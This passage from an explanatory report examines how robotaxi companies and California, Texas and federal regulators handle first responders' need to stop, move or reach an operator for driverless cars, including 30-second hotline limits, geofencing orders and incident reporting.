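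Luttropp argued that the companies should first make their cars work alike, and the training would follow. The first steps in taking control of a car are the easiest to standardize because they depend least on the vehicle's design. Every robotaxi could have a phone number and a call button in the same place, and show the same light when it is safe to approach. The last step will have to vary as long as some cars have a steering wheel and others do not.

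One argument for waiting to set a standard is that the cars are still changing, and a standard written too early could lock in a poor method. Waymo added its QR code only after responders said they forgot the phone number, and a rule requiring every company to use a phone number might have discouraged that change. A standard could avoid this problem by specifying the result, such as reaching a person with one action, and leaving the choice of equipment to each company. Patrick said in 2023 that he sat on two national committees working on common steps and basic training for responders. Three years later, Chandler's fire chief was still asking for one standard approach.

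### Whose time it takes

Even if a company offers training for free, the city pays its staff while they attend. A 90-minute session for all 3,600 of San Francisco's police officers and firefighters would take 5,400 working hours. Separate sessions from three companies would take 16,200 hours, or nearly eight years for one full-time employee, not counting refreshers. Waymo's half-hour version would cut its share to 1,800 hours. A common procedure that responders had to learn only once would save more time.

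Patrick told the commission that Waymo would have trained many more of the city's responders if the departments had had the time and allowed it. San Francisco wanted the companies to put more of the effort into their own cars and staff. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) asked for cars that are better at recognising caution tape, cones and wires, and for better training of remote advisers. When the city had reviewed sample incidents with the companies, both had blamed errors by those advisers. The city also wanted responders to help design and test the improvements, and the companies to cover the city's costs.

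The federal regulator has since moved closer to the city's view. In July 2026, its head, Jonathan Morrison, warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with responders, according to CarPro's *NHTSA To Driverless Cars* (2026). Training police cannot prevent some of that interference. In Los Angeles, a Waymo drove through an intersection that patrol cars had blocked and passed officers holding a suspect at gunpoint, according to EMS1's *When there's no driver to talk to*. The officers had to direct the car out of the scene while they made the arrest, and could not have stopped to scan a code. The police department said the incident had not affected their tactics.

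Responders still need to know how to keep a car from moving, cut its power and get a passenger out, because they will have to do this after crashes however well the software drives. They already learn similar skills for other electric cars, and it is reasonable for the public to pay for this training. Training them to move a company's undamaged car out of a traffic lane mainly makes up for the company's shortcomings, so the company has a stronger duty to pay for it, including the cost of covering trainees' shifts.

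A department is in a better position to ask for that before the cars arrive. Firefighters in Portland, Oregon, want the City Council to address their concerns about Waymo before allowing the cars on the streets, according to Z100 Portland's *Firefighter Concerns Over Waymo* (2026).

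## What the law requires of companies

Cities in California have little power over robotaxi companies, so the state sets most of the rules. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to meet the emergency duties in section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code (text in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751*, 2024). The legislature passed the section in 2024 as part of Assembly Bill 1777, and it applies to any "manufacturer" of vehicles that run without a human operator on board. California counts a company that fits self-driving equipment to a car built by another company as a manufacturer, so Waymo is responsible for its Jaguars.

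The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to these companies, adopted detailed regulations in April 2026. They differ from the statute in a few places that matter to a crew waiting beside a stalled car.

### Thirty seconds to an answer

Companies must give emergency officials two ways to reach a human operator. The first is a telephone line, free to public agencies, that is open whenever one of the company's driverless cars is on a public road. An operator must answer within 30 seconds. The second is a two-way voice device on each car, which must let officials nearby reach an operator within 30 seconds of asking for one.

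Dispatchers count as emergency officials, as do police officers and other first responders. A company must therefore answer a 911 centre calling on behalf of a firefighter without a phone as quickly as it would answer the firefighter.

Both time limits run only until the operator answers. The operator can then ask for the licence plate, check a badge number, try to move the car remotely and consult a colleague, and the law sets no deadline for any of these steps. A recorded menu would not satisfy the rule, because a human has to answer. It would arguably be enough for a human to answer and immediately put the caller on hold, although that would defeat the rule's purpose.

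The time limit for the voice device starts when an official makes a request through it. Banging on the window, as fire crews did in North Beach and on Post Street in 2023, may not trigger it. Crews need to know where the call button is before this limit can help them.

The operator must also have "situational awareness" of all the company's cars on public roads, but the statute does not define that term. It could mean that the operator must already know which cars are on a street when a dispatcher asks for it to be cleared, or only that the operator must be able to look up a car on a screen once a caller has read out its plate.

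The statute requires the operator who answers to have the power to deal with the car, but the DMV's rules for commercial services are looser on this point. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) requires the company to certify separately that someone will answer within 30 seconds and that it has staff with that power. A company could read this as permission to have a call-taker answer and then transfer the caller to a specialist, but relying on that reading would be risky because a regulation cannot override a statute.

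### What the operator must be able to do

The statute requires an operator to be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The "or" could mean that any one of these is enough. If so, a company whose staff could only immobilise a car would comply, even if the car was in front of a fire station.

The other reading is that the operator must be able to do whichever of the three the official needs. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* repeats the list in its requirements for remote assistants, but there it includes letting an official move the car only if the car has an override system. If a single ability were enough, companies without such a system would not need that exception. This supports this reading but does not prove it, and a court might have to settle the question.

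The choice of reading matters most to Waymo. Its staff can immobilise a Jaguar and release it to a police officer, but they normally move it only by proposing a path that the software may reject. On the stricter reading, proposing a path probably would not count as making the car move "as directed". Tesla would have less trouble with that requirement because its staff can drive a car directly at low speed.

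Even on the stricter reading, operators must be *able* to do these things but are not required to do them whenever a firefighter asks. During traffic stops and vehicle inspections, the DMV also requires remote assistants to obey a police officer's commands and not move the car until the officer tells them to. That duty covers neither firefighters nor a car that has stalled by itself.

### Access to the override system

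A separate clause covers cars with an override system that someone at the scene can use. In an emergency, the company must give police and firefighters access to that system so that they can immobilise the car or move it as necessary. This is the closest California comes to giving a crew the right to drive a robotaxi away, and it has four limits.

The requirement applies only in an emergency, which the statute defines as a sudden, unexpected event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A car in front of a fire engine on its way to a call clearly qualifies. The empty Waymo on Tioga Road in 2023 probably would not have qualified, so Waymo could probably still refuse that firefighter today.

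The clause covers "law enforcement and firefighters", which leaves out paramedics who do not work for a fire department. They can use the hotline and ask the operator to let them move the car, but they have no right of their own to the override system.

It also sets no time limit for releasing the car. The only deadline that applies to the call is for answering it, so a company that answered in ten seconds and released the car five minutes later would have met that deadline.

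The clause does not require any car to have an override system. A Zoox robotaxi has no controls that a firefighter could use, so Zoox has nothing to give access to. The company must still answer within 30 seconds and have staff who can immobilise or move the car. Tesla's Cybercab is harder to classify. The clause does not mention a steering wheel, so touchscreen controls could count as an override system if they let a responder move the car.

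So a company can avoid this duty by leaving the controls out. That may be reasonable if its staff can reliably move the car, but when the car has lost its connection or power, a crew can only push it or call a tow truck.

Companies must also train police and firefighters to use the override system and review that training regularly. The DMV's rules for driverless testing require a yearly review and regular training on what to do when a car is stuck in a traffic lane. Applicants must list the agencies they have trained and the dates. Neither the statute nor the DMV's rules set a minimum length for the training or a minimum share of the local force that must receive it, so Waymo's 20-minute session could qualify.

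### Two minutes to instruct the fleet

The statute also covers emergency geofencing messages, like the two San Francisco sent about the Chinatown fire during the blackout. An official identifies the place by an address, intersection, coordinates or another customary method, and sets an initial duration that can be extended. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

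The statute does not require the cars to be out of the area within two minutes, or by any other deadline. A Waymo three blocks inside the area still has to drive out through whatever traffic the emergency has caused, and a stalled car may not be able to leave at all.

An early version of the bill would have placed a stronger duty on companies, requiring them to certify that their cars could respond to and comply with geofencing, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024). The final version instead regulates the geofencing instruction.

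The DMV then made a similar change. Commenters objected that its draft created geofencing duties beyond those in the statute, and the department agreed. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains that the department rewrote the definition of an avoidance area so that companies must issue a direction to their fleets.

The DMV's public announcement was stronger than the text it adopted. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV said that any car already in the zone "must exit", and that violations could lead to limits on a company's permit. An incident commander who relied on the announcement would expect an empty street, but the adopted text only justifies expecting that the company has told its cars to leave.

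| Time limit | When it starts | When it ends | What can still take longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds, telephone | An official calls the line | A human operator picks up | Identifying the car, checking the caller and releasing the car |
| 30 seconds, voice device | An official makes a request through the device | The official reaches an operator | The same steps, apart from identifying the car |
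| 2 minutes, geofencing | The company receives the message | The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area | The cars' journey out, and the removal of any that have stalled |
| 30 business days, setting up geofencing | An official gives notice of wanting to send messages | The company supplies the information needed to send them | The agency's own preparation |

A fire department that first asks about geofencing on the day of a wildfire may have to wait six weeks for the details, so it makes sense for departments to give notice as soon as a company applies to operate locally.

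### Certificates and permits that do not expire

The statute itself contains only one sanction. The DMV cannot renew or reinstate a company's permit, or approve an expansion of where and how its cars operate, unless the company certifies that it fully complies with the rules on the telephone line, the voice device and the override system.

Companies that are still testing have to certify compliance each time they renew their permits, which last two years. A company that charges for driverless rides needs a deployment permit, which stays valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. Because this permit doesn't need to be renewed, the company has to certify compliance only when it wants to change something or regain a lost permit.

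Growing companies often want to enter a new area, use a new type of road, run at different hours or add another model of car. Each of these changes needs the DMV's approval, and since July each application has required the new certifications. Waymo's Ojai van began carrying riders on 28 May, about a month before the requirement took effect.

But the DMV's list of changes that need approval does not include adding cars of an approved model in an approved area, so Waymo could multiply its fleet in San Francisco without certifying again that it has enough people to answer the phone. This is a serious gap, because the number of cars largely determines how many calls come in. The state could close it by requiring a new certificate each time a fleet grows by, say, a quarter.

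A certificate is also only the company's own statement. The DMV can punish a company for submitting false or misleading information, but its rules do not require anyone to test the hotline before the DMV accepts the certificate.

### What the plans must contain

Driverless car companies in California were already writing plans for responders before 2026. The state's rules, explained in the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018), also required them to have a remote operator available to help police whenever a car was operating. Those rules set no deadline for answering.

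The 2026 regulations set out what a first responder interaction plan has to cover. For a crew that wants a car moved, the most useful items are:

- the dedicated telephone number and instructions for the voice device
- how to recognise self-driving mode, switch it off and confirm that it is off
- how to disconnect the power
- how to tell whether anyone is inside
- how to drive the car off the road or remove it some other way
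- how to work with the company's staff when towing it

The instructions for moving the car must let responders act "independently or in concert with" the company's staff. The "or" apparently allows Waymo to keep requiring a call before it unlocks the controls.

The law does not require companies to explain when their staff may refuse to release a car, what proof of identity they will accept, or how long a release normally takes. An officer who has read the instructions is most likely to be delayed by not knowing these things.

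The DMV requires companies to review their plans at least once a year and update them in light of incidents with responders. If a company changes its cars in a way that materially affects how crews deal with them, it must send the revised plan to the DMV and the California Highway Patrol before operating the changed cars on public roads. A department that keeps printed copies should therefore check for a new version at least once a year.

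### What companies must report

The regulations also require companies to report "vehicle immobilizations". The term covers only cases in which a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, either at the scene or remotely. Companies with deployment permits report these cases every quarter, starting with the first full quarter after the rules took effect. For a rule adopted on 28 April, that would be July to September 2026.

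Each report gives the time and place, how many minutes the car stood still before a person drove it, and who or what moved it. It also shows whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, a fire station or a police station, whether it interfered with an emergency scene, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck within 50 metres.

San Francisco could use these reports to answer questions it has been asking for years, such as how often its firefighters drive Waymos away and how their times compare with those of company workers.

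But the definition leaves out cars that eventually drive off by themselves. The Waymo that held up a battalion chief on Noe Street for about six minutes in 2023 turned around without anyone driving it, so the company would not have to report a similar case now. More than 96% of the stops in the December 2025 blackout also ended without anyone driving the car, so at most 64 would have been reportable, and fewer if some of those cars were outside a traffic lane.

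The form also has no entry for when a responder first contacted the company, when someone answered or when the company released the car. A 20-minute stop could include 19 minutes on hold or 19 minutes before anyone called, so the DMV cannot use these reports to check the 30-second limit. Adding those three times to the form would fix this.

The public may not see everything companies submit to the DMV. Companies can mark parts as confidential business information if they justify it, and supply a redacted version for release.

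### What happens to a company that breaks the rules

Section 38751 contains no fine for a slow answer. An earlier version of Assembly Bill 1777 would have listed graded penalties, such as limits on a company's operating area or hours, but lawmakers removed them. The DMV put similar penalties into its own regulations. It can now:

- reduce the number of cars a company runs in an area
- shrink the area or limit the types of road and weather in which the cars operate
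- shorten the hours of service
- require a driver or support worker in the car

It can also suspend or revoke a permit, normally after 30 days' written notice to a company with a deployment permit. If the cars pose an imminent hazard, it can act at once. The company can ask for a hearing and can have a restriction lifted by showing it has fixed the problem.

The graded penalties are an improvement, because a regulator that can only shut a company down will hesitate to do so over a slow hotline. Reducing the fleet is also a fitting penalty, since the same staff should then have fewer calls to answer. Still, the DMV is unlikely to restrict a permit for a single call that took 50 seconds to answer. It would need evidence of a pattern, which the quarterly reports will not provide.

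Cities can collect that evidence by having their 911 centres log when each call to a company began and when a person answered. If a city sends the DMV a credible complaint, the department can demand the company's account and records, and failure to respond is a ground for suspension. A dispatcher could ring each hotline at a random hour once a week and time the answer. Fifty such calls would reveal more about ordinary waits than the few incidents that reach the news, though they would not show how quickly calls are answered in a blackout.

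Little information has emerged since the limit took effect. Mariano Elias of San Francisco's fire department complained about unreliable QR codes in July 2026, but he may have been describing calls from before that month.

### Which delays a quick answer would have removed

The older cases show what the 30-second limit can achieve. Suppose it had applied in every city since 2023 and every company had obeyed it:

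| Case | Would the limit have shortened the delay? | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hayes Street hose, 24 January 2023 | No, the five minutes began after an officer reached an operator | All five minutes |
| North Beach, 5 June 2023 | No, the firefighter was already talking to Waymo | More than two minutes |
| North Beach, 7 June 2023 | Possibly, but nobody recorded when Waymo answered | An unknown part of the eight minutes |
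| San Francisco blackout, 20 December 2025 | Yes, by most of the time dispatchers spent on the phone | The work of clearing the cars |
| Austin shooting, 1 March 2026 | Hardly, since the officer was in the driver's seat about 30 seconds after scanning the code | Nearly a minute to switch modes and drive away |
| Dallas explosion, 28 May 2026 | Yes, by more than 30 seconds | 2 minutes 8 seconds for control of the car |
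| San Francisco fireworks, 4 July 2026 | No, the limit was already in force and the cars had flat batteries | Up to four hours for some removals |

At individual scenes, the limit would have saved seconds more often than minutes, because most of the measurable delay came after someone answered. In Dallas, the deputy would have needed about three minutes instead of three and a half.

During the blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers spent most of two hours and 36 minutes waiting for Waymo to answer 31 calls. If Waymo had answered each call within 30 seconds, they would have waited no more than 15 and a half minutes in total.

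Waymo could have met the limit that evening with a small number of employees. The calls came about once every ten minutes and lasted five minutes on average, including time on hold. Three employees who did nothing else could have answered about 99% of such calls within 30 seconds, according to the standard formula for call-centre queues. Waymo would have needed more than three, because calls come in bursts during real emergencies and officers in the street were calling too. But it would not have needed dozens, as long as those employees did not also have to handle requests for help sent by the cars.

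The rule may be most useful during outages, for which it makes no exception. A company that has the same staff handle both stalled cars and calls from fire dispatchers risks breaking the law when the city most needs an answer.

A third time limit, running from when the company answers the call to when it releases the car, would address the remaining delays. Staff might skip the identity check or overlook a sleeping passenger to meet the limit. Setting it at one minute, with an exception when the operator gives a safety reason for waiting, would reduce that risk. Companies would also have to record why a release took longer, which nobody outside them can find out now.

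### Texas

Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked first responders. Companies there need a licence and an emergency response plan, and the state will oversee their fleets more closely, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

A state that requires a licence can withhold it from a company that performs badly. A plan can help an officer who, like the deputy in Dallas, does not know how to contact the company. It can shorten the wait after the officer has pressed the right button only if it commits the company to answering within a set time.

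California's rule is easier to enforce because it limits hotline waits to 30 seconds, which anyone can time. The longest waits Austin officials have described, three minutes, are six times that limit. Texas cities could ask companies to promise the same 30 seconds in their plans. Waymo and any other company that operates in both states already has to staff a hotline to that standard in California.

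### The federal letter of July 2026

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) warned developers of driverless cars by letter on 8 July, a week after California's emergency rules took effect. NHTSA (2026) called the cars' failure to detect and respond properly to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a design that is inadequate even when nothing has broken. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the excuse that such scenes are rare "edge cases".

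He told companies to put their resources into the problem immediately and promised to schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. He warned that the agency would use its enforcement powers against developers that did not deal with significant safety concerns.

The letter is mainly about how the cars drive. Morrison set no limit on how long a company may take to answer a call or release a car, and he did not mention hotlines or manual controls. A company could satisfy him by improving its software, even if a deputy still had to wait two minutes to take manual control of a car.

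A federal standard for handing over a car would spare departments from depending on what each state happens to require.

Morrison pointed out that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail. Axios reported in mid-July that it was unclear how his agency, NHTSA, would punish a company for the same thing, and that it had not opened a safety investigation, though it often does for similar concerns.

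The agency was also removing obstacles for the industry. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter, lists streamlined exemptions from vehicle standards among the agency's achievements. It also announces work on the first national performance standards for driverless cars and the first major federal safety guidance for their developers since 2017. Either could include a test of how quickly a responder can take control, though the release does not mention one.

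California's DMV may immediately suspend a company's cars from commercial service if NHTSA, the federal auto safety regulator, has an open recall of their self-driving system. A recall over problems at emergency scenes would let the state suspend the affected cars without first proving that the company had answered the phone too slowly.
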